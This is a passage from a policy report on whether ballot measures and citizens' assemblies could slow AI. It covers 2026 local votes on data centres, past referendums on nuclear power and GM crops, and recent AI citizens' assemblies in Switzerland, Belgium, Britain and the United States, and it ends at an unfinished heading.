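A campaign called Ohio Residents for Responsible Development tried to put a much larger restriction on the ballot, an amendment to the state constitution that would have banned new data centres with a power demand above 25 megawatts. The attorney general cleared it for signature gathering on 26 March. The campaign then had until 1 July to collect 413,487 valid signatures, or more than 4,000 a day. The measure did not qualify for 2026, though it could return in a later election.

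This would have been the closest thing to a statewide vote on AI infrastructure. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures*, an analysis for businesses that follow state policy, concluded that the measure could block the large facilities that companies need to train and run AI. It also noted that companies can lobby for changes to a bill but have little opportunity to influence the text of an initiative once it qualifies.

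Two more local votes were scheduled for December. On 1 December, Clarksville, Arkansas, was due to vote on two ordinances authorising up to $55 billion in industrial development revenue bonds for a campus planned by the developer Serverfarm, according to Ghost, in *Arkansas voters face a $55 billion decision*. The company, rather than the town, normally repays bonds of this kind. No report of the result was available in early December. Because the ordinances concerned financing, a no vote would not have banned the campus, but it could have made it more expensive to build.

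The other vote is set for 15 December in North Dakota, possibly in Mandan, though no available report confirms the location. In September, Mandan residents handed in more than 700 signatures for a 25-megawatt cap on data centres' power use, hoping to get it on the November ballot. According to Prairie Public's *Mandan group wants data centers limited to 25 megawatts of power use* (2026), organiser Susan Beehler said they chose that figure because similar petitions elsewhere had survived without a big legal challenge.

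### Do local limits slow AI?

Voters gave mostly local reasons, objecting to having a large industrial building nearby. Keith Durkin, who directs the institute for civics and public policy at Ohio Northern University, said city, suburban and rural residents shared concerns about rising electricity bills and grid reliability. An organiser who knocked on doors in northern Florida said people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time. Water, noise and the loss of farmland also came up repeatedly.

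Some evidence suggests that opinions about AI itself played a part. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports an exit poll in which voters who thought AI did more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who expected AI to help society were more open to one. This gives some support to Krueger's argument that the votes were really about AI. However, fights over local projects could instead have made people think worse of AI. There were also exceptions, such as Kerkvliet in Harwood, who disliked AI but thought the data centre was good for the town.

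The measures slow AI only if developers can't build elsewhere, and the evidence so far suggests that they usually can. Hankey believed that a refusal by Harwood would have sent the campus to Fargo, ten miles away. Beehler openly hoped that developers would "move on to another area". About 40 of the more than 35,000 municipalities and townships in the United States adopted limits in November. Far fewer than 35,000 have enough land and electricity for an AI campus, but 40 refusals are still few. The law firm concluded that the votes did not change the strong underlying demand for data centres.

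Moving a project takes time, because the developer has to find land, arrange a power supply and apply for permits again, and may face another petition. It takes longer if neighbouring communities copy one another, as they have around Monterey Park. Some delay is therefore plausible, especially for the largest campuses, but no available study measures it, and no company is known to have postponed a training run because of a local vote.

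Share prices are weak evidence that investors expect the votes to have some effect. Freedom Bunker reported that the Nasdaq, an American stock index heavy in technology companies, was down more than 5% two days after the election, and named moratoriums as a central worry. But the fall can't be attributed to the 41 local measures, because Democrats had also just won both chambers of Congress and Microsoft was reportedly winding down a deal to rent AI computing capacity from Oracle.

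Any effect on frontier models would also be delayed. Harwood approved Applied Digital's campus in September 2025, and the company expects it to reach full capacity in 2027. If other projects take about as long, the November votes will mostly affect data centres that would have opened in 2028 or later. Until then, companies can train models at sites they have already built or had approved.

State governments could have a larger effect, because a developer cannot escape a statewide rule by moving to the next town. So far, officials rather than voters have made these decisions. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data-centre construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState. Oregon has paused certain permits for new and expanded data centres. In Texas, which has more than 400 data centres, Governor Greg Abbott paused new connections to the power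 grid during an energy audit. His elected successor, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium until the state has more thorough regulation.

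## How did earlier votes and citizen panels on risky technologies turn out?

Voters have stopped some risky technologies and let others go ahead. In 1978, Austrians voted by a margin of one percentage point not to switch on a finished nuclear plant. In 1998, Swiss voters rejected strict limits on genetic engineering by two to one. They had voted on nuclear power in 1990, when they approved a ten-year pause in building plants and, on the same day, rejected a phase-out of existing ones.

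| Vote | What the ballot proposed | Result | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 5 November 1978 | Starting up the Zwentendorf nuclear plant | 50.5% no | 64.1% |
| Sweden, 23 March 1980 | Three plans for ending nuclear power | 18.9%, 39.1% and 38.7%, with 3.3% blank | 75.6% |
| Switzerland, 23 September 1990 | A ten-year moratorium on new nuclear plants | 54.5% yes | 40.4% |
| Switzerland, the same day | Phasing out nuclear power | 52.9% no | 40.4% |
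| Switzerland, 7 June 1998 | Bans on genetically modified (GM) animals, on releasing GM organisms and on related patents | 67% no | 41% |
| Switzerland, 27 November 2005 | A five-year moratorium on GM crops and animals in farming | 55.7% yes | 42.3% |
| Taiwan, 23 August 2025 | Keeping the Maanshan nuclear plant in operation if it was safe | 74.2% yes, but too few votes to pass | 29.5% |

Sweden's vote was advisory. The others had legal force, although the winning side in Taiwan did not reach the minimum number of yes votes required by law.

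### Austria's finished reactor

Austria's nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, on the Danube north-west of Vienna, was ready by 1978, but people had been fighting it for years. Resistance began early in Vorarlberg, where residents also opposed a Swiss reactor near the border, and was strong in the Waldviertel, where the authorities wanted to store nuclear waste. Naturschutzbund, an Austrian conservation group, says the government called a referendum under this pressure and took a clear yes for granted.

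The ballot asked whether a law that parliament had passed that June should take effect. It described the law as covering the peaceful use of nuclear energy and added in brackets that this meant starting up Zwentendorf. *Volksabstimmungen* (Zeinhofer, 2020), a collection of referendum results from the small town of Pregarten, reproduces the wording. The town voted no by 804 to 800.

The national vote was almost as evenly split. Austria-Forum's encyclopedia entry *Volksabstimmung* puts it at 50.5% against, a margin of about 30,000 votes. Forum Politische Bildung's *Wendepunkte und Kontinuitäten* (1998), a history for civic education, calls the result the surprising climax and end of Austria's nuclear debate.

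It is hard to say how many of those voters opposed nuclear power. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of the reactor. A switch by only about 15,000 voters would have reversed the result. Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election.

Parliament nevertheless treated the result as final. In December 1978 it passed a law banning nuclear power production unless another referendum approved it, and in 1999 it added a ban to the constitution. Zwentendorf has never produced nuclear electricity.

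### Sweden's three options

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, Sweden's political parties agreed to hold a referendum on nuclear power. All three options on the ballot included eventually phasing it out, so nobody could vote to keep it permanently.

The full texts of the three options in Sweden's 1980 nuclear power referendum appear in *Resultat från folkomröstningen om kärnkraft den 23 mars 1980* (1980), the official count by Statistiska centralbyrån, Sweden's statistics office. Option 3 would have closed the six reactors then in service within ten years and started no others. Options 1 and 2 would have phased out nuclear power only as fast as jobs and prosperity allowed. In the meantime, Sweden could use up to twelve reactors, counting those finished or under construction, so the number in service could double before the phase-out was complete.

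Options 1 and 2 had identical text on the front of the ballot paper. The back of option 2 added promises of energy conservation, public ownership of nuclear plants and a tax on excess profits from hydroelectric power. The Social Democrats sponsored option 2. The conservative Moderates, who objected to public ownership, backed option 1.

Option 2 came first, but it beat option 3 by only 22,433 votes out of nearly 4.8 million. But options 1 and 2 shared the same reactor policy, a slower phase-out, and together they won 58% of the vote.

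Officials disagreed about what Swedes had decided in their 1980 vote on nuclear power. The CIA's *Sweden* (1980), a memorandum written for the US Treasury twelve days after the vote, reported that voters had accepted an expansion of nuclear power by 53% to 39%. The first figure doesn't match the official count, but the interpretation is reasonable, since the result allowed two completed reactors to start. The Swedish parliament interpreted the same result as a mandate to close every reactor, which the ballot text also supported, and set a deadline of 2010.

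Living near a reactor didn't clearly turn people against nuclear power. Option 3 got only 24.9% in Malmöhus county, home of the Barsebäck plant, its lowest share in the country. In Halland, which had the Ringhals plant, it got 42.8%, somewhat above the national average. The county figures can't separate the effect of a nearby plant from local politics, but they give reason not to assume that the people closest to a technology will always be the most eager to stop it.

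Sweden completed all twelve nuclear reactors by 1985 and did not close the first until 1999. Parliament abandoned the phase-out in 2010, the original deadline, and allowed companies to replace old reactors. Owners later closed several, mainly for economic reasons. Six were still running in 2025, the same number as at the time of the referendum.

### The Swiss pause and what came after it

After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, Swiss opponents of nuclear power launched two citizens' initiatives. The Social Democrats proposed gradually shutting down existing plants. A regional action committee, backed by about 200 organisations, proposed a ten-year halt to licences for new ones. The halt covered every stage from planning to operation and applied to any facility without a federal building permit by 30 September 1986 (Menzi 2010, *Denkpause statt Sofortausstieg*). The committee's first target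 was a planned reactor at Kaiseraugst. The developers abandoned that project before the vote, but the committee kept its initiative because two other sites were still under discussion.

The government opposed both proposals, arguing that a ten-year halt would hold back nuclear technology and cut Switzerland off from new developments. Both chambers of parliament also voted against the moratorium, by 85 to 59 and 33 to 7. The committee answered that a pause would allow a careful change of direction and would not rule out a return to nuclear power if electricity did run short.

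A Swiss constitutional amendment needs a majority of voters and a majority of cantons, the country's regions. According to Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 23. September 1990* (1991), the government's official record, the moratorium passed by 946,077 votes to 789,209 and easily won the cantons. The phase-out lost by 915,739 to 816,289. (Menzi gives the turnout as 39.2%, but the official record has 40.4%.)

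The pause received 129,788 more yes votes than the exit, so at least that many people must have supported only the pause. They made up only about 7% of voters, but both initiatives would have won a popular majority if they had voted yes twice, and both would have failed if they had voted no twice. In a survey after the vote, supporters of the pause said that they wanted, above all, ten years to think and look into alternatives. They also mentioned the risks of nuclear energy. Opponents feared a shortage of electricity.

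The pause caused little disruption because no company had to stop building a plant. It ended on schedule in 2000. In 2003 voters rejected both an extension and another proposal to phase out nuclear power, and in 2016 they rejected fixed closing dates for the existing reactors.

Swiss voters changed course in 2017, six years after the Fukushima disaster in Japan, when 58% approved an energy law that banned new nuclear plants and promoted renewable power. The ban had no end date, but the law let existing plants keep running.

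That decision is now in doubt. Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament reopens door to nuclear power* reported that parliament has backed an amendment to lift the ban on new nuclear plants. Swissinfo's *Switzerland edges toward lifting ban on new nuclear plants* attributes the change mainly to climate targets and to worries about energy imports since the invasion of Ukraine. Electric heating and cars will need more power just as the old reactors close.

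Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a vote on the amendment and handed in more than 131,800 in October 2026, according to Le News' *Swiss parties submit referendum to preserve ban on new nuclear power plants* (2026). Priska Wismer-Felder, a member of parliament from the Centre Party, argues that Switzerland can spend each franc only once and should spend it on renewables. Vanessa Gassler-Meury, who campaigns for new reactors, replies that solar power is intermittent and that the country needs a steady supply in winter, when it already depends on imports. The vote is due in February 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to vote on nuclear power in February 2027*.

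### A majority that lost in Taiwan

Taiwan's last working reactor, at the Maanshan plant, shut down on 17 May 2025 when its 40-year licence expired. It had been supplying about 3% of the island's electricity. A few days later the legislature agreed to hold a referendum on restarting it. According to Focus Taiwan's *Referendum on extending No. 3 nuclear power plant operation defeated* (2025), the ballot asked whether the plant should continue operating once the authorities confirmed there were no safety concerns.

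Voters in Taiwan backed restarting a nuclear reactor by 4,341,432 votes to 1,511,693, according to election commission figures published by IFES (2025), an organisation that tracks elections. The proposal still failed because it also needed the support of a quarter of all registered voters, or about 5 million people (Dalton, 2025, *Majority Vote For Restart Of Taiwan Reactor*). It fell roughly 660,000 votes short.

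Taiwan's proposal to restart a nuclear plant failed because it received fewer yes votes than the law required. World Nuclear News' *Taiwan's pro-nuclear vote fails to hit turnout threshold* (2025) wrongly attributes the failure to a turnout rule. With the same turnout, the proposal would have passed if about 85% of voters had said yes instead of 74%. It would also have passed if another 660,000 supporters had voted. Opponents could stay at home without helping the other side, so the 26% no vote is probably a poor measure of how many people opposed the restart.

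Timing made the threshold harder to reach. The referendum came less than a month after a major recall election, and Taiwan had held another nuclear vote in 2021. In *Analyzing the Narratives Behind Taiwan’s Third Nuclear Power Plant Referendum*, Li, Ho and Chen suggest that voters were tired of being asked to vote.

Taiwan's policy began to shift towards nuclear power even though the pro-nuclear side lost the 2025 referendum. The president said after the vote that Taiwan might reconsider nuclear power if it proved safe. *Taiwan, China*, published by the industry body World Nuclear Association, reports that in November 2025 the economics ministry found that restarting two plants was feasible. It also notes that voters had opposed the nuclear phase-out in a 2018 referendum, but the government kept the policy anyway.

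### Genetic engineering on the Swiss ballot

In 1998, every Swiss canton rejected an initiative that would have changed the constitution to ban GM animals, the release of GM organisms into the environment, and patents on GM plants and animals. The initiative threatened medical research as well as farming, because laboratories use GM mice to study disease. Scientists marched and the pharmaceutical industry paid for a large campaign against it. Parliament had promised stricter legislation on genetic engineering, so voters who were uneasy about the technology could vote no and still expect some regulation.

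The 2005 initiative was much narrower. Its text, published in Fedlex's *Bundesbeschluss über die Volksinitiative «für Lebensmittel aus gentechnikfreier Landwirtschaft»* (2005), required Swiss farming to stay free of genetic engineering for five years. During that time, nobody could import or sell GM seeds and plants for use in the environment, or GM animals for food production, but medical research could continue.

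Opponents called the proposal dishonest, saying its backers wanted a permanent ban, had moved from ten years to five only because they had to, and would still call genetic engineering unnatural after the five years. Voters accepted it by 1,125,835 to 896,482, with a majority in every canton, according to the Schweizerischer Bundesrat's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 27. November 2005* (2006). Hirter and Linder's *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005* puts the turnout at 42.3%, almost the same as in 1998.

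The two votes were on different questions, so they don't show that the Swiss turned against genetic engineering in those seven years. A voter who valued medical research and saw no hurry to plant GM maize could reject the first proposal and accept the second without changing her mind.

The opponents were right to doubt that the moratorium would end after five years. Parliament has extended it several times, most recently until the end of 2030. During the pause, the Swiss National Science Foundation ran a research programme on GM plants, which reported in 2012 that it had found no harm to health or the environment specific to genetic engineering. Parliament still extended the moratorium again later that year, which shows that a pause justified as time to gather evidence can continue after the evidence arrives. Consumers remained wary and Swiss farmers showed little interest in GM crops, so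 few people pushed to end the moratorium.

### The Cambridge review board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines with four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 for the least risky experiments to P4 for the most risky.

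Harvard University planned to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Several of its biologists objected, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings at which scientists contradicted one another before the city council. In July the council called for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments in the city, which also affected the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It later extended the moratorium while a new body, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, finished its work.

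The board had eight members, none of whom worked on recombinant DNA. A heating-oil dealer chaired it, and the others included a nurse, a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor and a philosopher of science. Half the members were women, and some had no scientific training. The board was not a mini-public in the modern sense, because city officials chose its members and did not design the group to match the city's population.

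The members met roughly twice a week for about four months. They visited laboratories, read the federal guidelines and questioned scientists from both sides. Late in the process they staged a mock trial in which opposing experts presented their cases and cross-examined each other. This let the members test claims they could not have checked alone, because a scientist who overstated an experiment's safety or danger had to defend the claim at once against an equally knowledgeable opponent.

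In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended that P3 research go ahead under the federal guidelines with several extra safeguards. It wanted laboratories to train staff, test the purity of the bacterial strains they used and check whether organisms had escaped or survived outside. It also recommended that each institution's safety committee include a community member, that a new city committee oversee the whole system and that P4 experiments remain banned. The council adopted the main recommendations on 7 February, probably creating the first American local law on recombinant DNA. The moratorium had lasted about seven months.

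The members understood enough of the science to write specific rules, some of which went beyond what federal experts had required. They also seem to have been right to let the work continue, since the feared accidents did not happen and federal officials relaxed their guidelines over the next few years.

It helped that they had months to work, a question about one type of laboratory, and access to leading scientists who disagreed openly. Their professional backgrounds probably helped too. The case shows that such a board can do the job, but one hand-picked group isn't enough to tell how often others would.

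Cambridge later became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology, so the ordinance did not drive the industry away. Some people credit the ordinance for this growth, because companies knew early on which rules applied to them. But Harvard and MIT would have attracted biotechnology companies anyway, so it is unclear whether the ordinance helped.

### "GM Nation?"

Britain held a much larger public debate, called "GM Nation?", in the summer of 2003, before deciding whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. The government paid for the debate, and an independent board ran it. The government also published separate reviews of the science and the economics. It promised to listen to the public but didn't commit to following its advice.

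Anyone could attend the more than 600 open meetings around the country, and about 37,000 people filled in questionnaires there or on the website. The board knew that people with strong opinions would be most likely to come, so it also recruited 77 members of the public who had not been active on the issue. They met in ten small groups, went away for two weeks to read and talk about GM crops, then met again.

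Participants in the open part of the debate were overwhelmingly hostile to GM crops. More than half of the questionnaire respondents said that Britain should never grow them, and 86% were unhappy about eating GM food. Members of the recruited groups began with fewer fixed opinions and were more willing to see possible benefits, especially for medicine and for poorer countries. They were also more likely to say they didn't know. After two weeks they had become more worried about the risks. Like the people at the open meetings, they distrusted the government and the large companies behind the technology, and they wanted more research before anyone planted the crops.

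The board concluded that the more people engaged with GM, the harder their attitudes became, but the evidence was thin because it came from 77 people over a fortnight. If the conclusion were true, the 37,000 questionnaires would roughly predict what everyone else would think after learning more. However, the people who filled them in had mostly made up their minds before they arrived.

A team led by Tom Horlick-Jones and Nick Pidgeon evaluated the exercise independently. In a survey of about 1,400 people soon after the debate, they found that 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it, and most of the rest had mixed feelings or no firm view. They agreed with the board that the British public was uneasy about GM crops, but thought the debate had probably exaggerated outright opposition. They also said the debate had been short of time and money and had failed to reach enough people who weren't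 already interested. They still saw value in it as an experiment, and most participants had been glad to take part.

In March 2004 the government approved one variety of GM maize in principle, with conditions. It ruled out the GM beet and oilseed rape it had tested, because field trials had found that the way farmers managed those crops harmed wildlife. Bayer, the company behind the maize, withdrew it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Britain ended up without commercial GM crops, as most questionnaire respondents had demanded, but more because of the field trials and Bayer's decision than because of the debate.

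### Pauses, wording and staying power

The table has too few votes to estimate how often the public chooses to stop a technology. Outside the table, Italians voted against nuclear power by large majorities in 1987 and 2011, each time soon after a disaster abroad, while official results of a 2024 referendum in Kazakhstan showed 71% in favour of building a nuclear plant. Accidents helped prompt several of these votes, and a vote soon after an accident may reflect fear that later fades. But four years after Chernobyl, most Swiss voters still chose to keep their existing reactors.

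Swiss voters were more willing to accept limits that left existing activities alone. The 1990 moratorium, the 2005 moratorium and the 2017 ban all applied to activities not yet under way in Switzerland, whereas the measures that failed in 1990, 1998 and 2016 would have closed working reactors or interfered with current research. The rejection of a longer nuclear moratorium in 2003 fits this pattern less well. If the pattern holds for AI, a ban on superintelligence, which does not exist, would be easier to pass than a rule that took chatbots away from their current users.

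The best evidence that wording matters is the pair of Swiss votes in 1990, because the same people answered both questions on the same day. Comparing the 1998 and 2005 votes gives weaker evidence, since opinion could have shifted in seven years. Sweden's voters may have understood the options on their ballot, but the result couldn't show how many of them wanted to keep nuclear power permanently, because the parties had left that choice out.

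How long a decision lasted had little to do with the size of the majority. Austria's decision had the smallest margin but lasted longest. Parliament wrote it into law within weeks, and it involved only one plant. Sweden's majority left the hard part, closing working, profitable reactors, to parliaments decades later, which postponed it. Swiss voters can reopen a decision themselves and have done so repeatedly on nuclear power, so the repeated votes don't seem like a failure of the system.

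Neither Cambridge nor Britain followed its panel with a public vote, though Ireland has since used citizens' assemblies to prepare for national referendums. The Cambridge board had to agree on rules, so its members had to work through the details of laboratory safety. The British groups only had to discuss their views, so it is less clear how well they could have weighed the technical evidence for an actual decision.

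### Where AI differs

Each of these binding votes applied to something in a particular place. The Zwentendorf reactor needed one government's permission to start and was useless without it. But a company can train an AI model in one country and serve it over the internet to customers almost anywhere. If Switzerland voted to stop training frontier models, Swiss residents could still use American ones, and the pace of development would hardly change.

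Nuclear power and genetic engineering also crossed borders, but more slowly than AI can. Austria's vote didn't stop Czechoslovakia from building reactors near the Austrian border. In 1978 a Harvard team had to fly with its materials to a high-containment laboratory in England to work on the human insulin gene, because American rules required a level of protection the team didn't have at home. A trained model is a computer file, so anyone who has a copy can send it abroad without moving people or equipment.

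The difference is clearest with the Swiss rule on GM crops, which bans the import and sale of particular kinds of seed. Inspectors can look for these seeds at the border and test for them in a field. A rule against importing an AI model would have to deal with downloads and foreign services whose models never enter the country.

AI also has no equivalent of the single reactor that Austrians voted on, because a developer that is refused permission for one data centre can usually build elsewhere. Voters could have more effect by regulating the developers themselves. Several developers are based in California, so this would give American voters far more influence over the pace of AI than Swiss or Austrian voters, even though people in all three countries would live with the results.

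## What have national and regional citizens' assemblies on AI recommended?

Citizens' assemblies on AI have mostly asked for public education, independent oversight, help for workers and human control over important decisions. None is known to have been asked directly whether AI development should slow or stop. The assemblies in Switzerland and Belgium had remits broad enough for members to raise the issue of speed themselves. Members of both did so, and both groups wanted governments to move faster.

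The six main cases date from 2023 to 2025 and ranged in size from 11 people to about 450.

### French-speaking Switzerland

The best-documented assembly met in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025. The AI centre at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, organised it with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in groups chosen by lottery, designed and ran the sessions. The AI centre and a private foundation, Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, paid for the project.

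Recruitment began with 7,000 addresses that the Federal Statistical Office drew at random. Each person received a letter with a link to a short questionnaire, which asked whether they were willing to attend for four days. According to the final report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), 734 people answered and 177 of them were interested and available. The organisers then chose 40 of these volunteers by lottery, adjusting each person's chance of selection so that the group would resemble the region's population in age, sex and education and include a spread of political views.

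The questionnaire also collected opinions on AI. Of the 734 respondents, 87% had used at least one AI tool. Views of AI's effect on society were almost evenly split, with 37% positive and 31% negative. Seven in ten respondents wanted the authorities to regulate AI development strictly. Only 10% had much trust in technology companies such as Google and OpenAI to develop AI responsibly, compared with 57% for universities. Most (63%) were very or extremely concerned that AI systems might become too powerful or uncontrollable.

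Respondents could also choose up to two priorities for Swiss AI policy. The EPFL AI Center's announcement, *AI, good servant, bad master*, reports that the top three were protecting personal data (68%), ethical guidelines and transparency (41%), and preventing uncontrolled AI (40%). None of the published questions was about how fast AI should develop.

The assembly took two weekends. On the first day, members heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the EPFL centre, and talked with two members of the national parliament. On the second day, they questioned more experts, then worked in small groups to name the problems they thought most important. They then held a preference vote, and by the evening they had eight clusters of issues.

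On the third day, members cut the eight clusters to five by merging some that overlapped and dropping one as a separate topic. Five groups then took one issue each and wrote one or two objectives for it. On the last day, the groups turned the objectives into proposals, some for politicians and others for society at large, and the whole assembly debated them. Members voted when they disagreed about which proposals to keep. Facilitators edited the wording on a large screen while everyone watched.

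For example, members began with the broad problem of preparing the world of work for AI. They aimed to anticipate the effects on jobs and to guarantee dignity and support for anyone whose job disappeared or changed. They developed four proposals from these aims, including a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

| Issue | Proposals to policymakers | Proposals to society |
|---|---|---|
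| Role of the state | A federal office for AI and new technologies; lasting funding for AI research | Politicians, experts and citizens guiding the strategy together; more research in Switzerland and abroad |
| Access and education | Expert bodies to train people and prevent harm; more money for sport, culture and social activities | Help for schools, media and associations that explain AI; local events that favour human contact |
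| Work | A tax or levy on providers that cause lasting job losses; support for career changes | Protective measures and updated training; a share of professional bodies' funds for retraining |
| Traceability | Federal recognition of a label for human work; stronger copyright | A tamper-proof label for human work; a right for authors to refuse AI the use of their work |
| Responsible practice | Legislation and an independent audit body; a federal task force on cybercrime | Courses on data protection, scams and the dangers of AI, starting in childhood |

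The organisers advertise 20 proposals, but the list has only 19, because the last issue has one proposal to society while the others have two each. The original French text from the EPFL AI Center, the only version that members formally approved, also lists 19.

Neither version gives vote totals, so the proposals can't be ranked by support. The closest measure of support is an exit survey in which 39 of the 40 members rated their satisfaction with the final report. The average rating was 10.4 out of 11, and none of them rated it negatively. But the survey covered the report as a whole, so a member could have rated it highly and still disliked a particular proposal, such as a new federal office.

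EPFL, the organiser, had an interest in one of the results. Members asked for lasting funding for AI research and named as possible recipients EPFL and Apertus, a Swiss language model that EPFL helped to build. They had heard about AI mainly from an EPFL professor. But the survey had found before the sessions that people in the region trusted universities far more than companies, and members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. They may well have reached the same view with another host, but the proposal to fund EPFL would carry more weight if someone else had run the event.

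The report's preamble, which summarises members' closing remarks, describes AI as developing "perhaps too rapidly for the pace of politics". In response, members called on politicians, institutions and the public to act without delay, but did not ask developers to slow down. They also wanted limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own, and did not want AI in every area of life.

A few of the proposals might still slow AI a little. If authors could refuse to let developers use their work, there would be less material to train models on, and a tax on job losses would make some AI products less profitable. More research money would tend to speed AI up. Members proposed these measures to help artists, workers and Swiss science, so the proposals are poor evidence of what the group thought about pace.

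No proposal deals directly with AI that escapes human control, although 63% of survey respondents were seriously worried about it. The issue members dropped on the third day might have been relevant, but the report doesn't name it. It may simply be easier for 40 people to agree in a weekend on school courses and labels than on a remedy for something experts dispute.

No official response from the Swiss government has come to light. Salathé hopes to repeat the exercise in all of Switzerland's language regions.

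### Belgium

Belgium's panel had closer ties to government, which commissioned it. The foreign ministry organised it during Belgium's six-month presidency of the Council of the European Union in 2024. The ministry sent 16,200 invitations, received 1,170 positive replies and drew 60 people by lot, with quotas for region, language, age, sex, education and social background. About a third were meant to be aged 16 to 25, since 16-year-olds were about to vote in European elections for the first time. Members met in Brussels over three weekends between February and April and received 320 euros each. Only three dropped out, according to Missions Publiques (2024), one of the three firms that ran the panel.

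The panel's main question was what members thought about the further development of AI in Europe. Members also had to consider its risks and opportunities, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. These instructions allowed them to answer that development should slow down. But the organisers steered them towards describing how AI might develop instead of telling particular institutions what to do, because they feared that detailed advice would soon be out of date.

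The panel started with demonstrations of 15 AI applications in fields such as health, defence and the media. The organisers deliberately left out how the technology works because they considered citizens' expertise to be social and human. Members then picked their own topics, and speakers from universities, companies and government responded to them. This gave members a lot of control over the agenda. But people who spend their first afternoon with working products will probably think of AI as a set of products, and are less likely to think of questions such as how large the next training run should be.

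The result was nine key messages. Members said AI should help people at work without replacing them, and schools should teach children to use it critically. They wanted more investment in European research, and international agreements on ethics, climate and social justice. They called for humans to remain responsible for decisions in medicine and war. They thought the EU's new AI Act should treat deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) as high-risk instead of low-risk. They worried that a few mostly non-European companies had the power to decide how AI develops.

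The panel was more explicit about pace than any other. It wanted the EU to make decisions faster to keep up with AI, with quick advice from independent experts instead of long-running committees. It also wanted Europe to build AI faster. Members recognised that global agreements and controls might slow European developers and benefit other powers, so they asked for a balance between promoting European values and "maintaining the rapid pace of development of AI in the EU".

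They were more willing to restrict individual products. One idea was to assess every use of AI against criteria such as its environmental impact and its value to society, and to penalise suppliers that did not meet them, which should discourage "useless applications". Another was to let the EU force companies to withdraw systems that broke European rules. Both are rules on release and use, in the terms used for ballot questions. The panel also supported more training and research.

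Members voted separately on whether to include each message in the report. The organisers say nearly all of them agreed every time but do not publish the counts. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, described the dissent as "3 minor comments", but some of the objections were substantive. One member objected that making polluters pay for AI's energy use would mostly punish research, and another asked why this should apply to AI when it did not apply to other software. Two doubted that the panel knew enough to comment on the economic system. One agreed with the message about human control but abstained because he felt he had hardly been able to take part in the debate.

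Members answered a questionnaire before and after the panel, and their views of AI became more favourable. Their average agreement with "I trust artificial intelligence" rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5, and worry about its development fell from 3.5 to 2.8. Agreement that AI threatened employment fell the most, from 2.9 to 1.5. This is hard to reconcile with their own report, in which they warn of unemployment, lost pay and a threat to many professions. Perhaps members thought governments could deal with these problems by starting early. The organisers rightly say that the figures apply only to the people on the panel.

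The panel presented its work on 25 May 2024. The foreign ministry hoped the work would inspire the next European Commission's 2024–2029 agenda and Belgium's own positions. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the beEU final event* reported that Dubravka Šuica, then a vice-president of the Commission, said at the event that Europe should leave no one behind and create transparent places to discuss AI. In a speech to the panel, which the Czech site Kurzy.cz reprinted, the Commission praised the nine messages as ambitious and responsible and noted members' wish to contribute, but made no visible commitment to adopt any of them.

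The panel met too late to have much chance of affecting the most important law, the AI Act. Negotiators had finished the Act before members first met, and EU governments gave it their final approval four days before the closing event. The press release, Press Club Brussels Europe's *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, acknowledged some differences between citizens' concerns and the Act, but by then resolving them would have required amending a law that had just passed. Members had asked above all for follow-up. They complained that the Belgian media had taken little interest in them, and told politicians that the job was "not finished".

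### Britain and the United States

The UK People's Panel on AI met for a week in autumn 2023, while the British government was hosting its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data, brought together 11 members of the public from across England. They questioned experts, followed the news from Bletchley and went to events at the AI Fringe, a public programme that ran alongside the summit. The summit's guests were mostly officials, company leaders and researchers.

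Members of the People's Panel on AI presented their recommendations on 3 November. *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5* (Davies, 2023) reports that the first was to create a global governing body for AI that would include citizens. Such a body could in theory limit the pace of development, though the panel isn't known to have asked for this.

There is no known formal government reply to the panel. It was followed mainly by publicity and discussion among people already interested in the subject. Over the next few months the organisers wrote a policy brief, and two members, Janet and Sharif, spoke at a digital ethics conference held by the industry body techUK, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024). With 11 members and one week, the panel was more a demonstration that the public could take part than an attempt to measure what the public wanted.

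Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, held the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI in October 2023 with the Center for New Democratic Processes, a nonprofit that runs citizens' juries. Forty randomly selected residents met by video over eight days, in what Brookings described as the country's first national deliberative event on AI. Members came from 21 states and ranged from college students to retirees, according to *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, an article by the research team in Tech Policy Press. They were paid for their time.

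The members had to work out how risky particular uses of AI were and who should be accountable for them. The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Public Opinion on AI* lists these uses as government administration, health care, internet search and face recognition. A member could conclude that the police should stop using face recognition, but the task did not cover whether OpenAI should train a larger model. The researchers had no power to carry out the members' conclusions, and no federal agency is known to have responded.

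This is the most frustrating of the six cases for anyone interested in the pace of AI development. Only the US government could directly regulate most of the frontier companies, but the American assembly's members spent eight days on questions other than pace.

### Taiwan and the Irish jury

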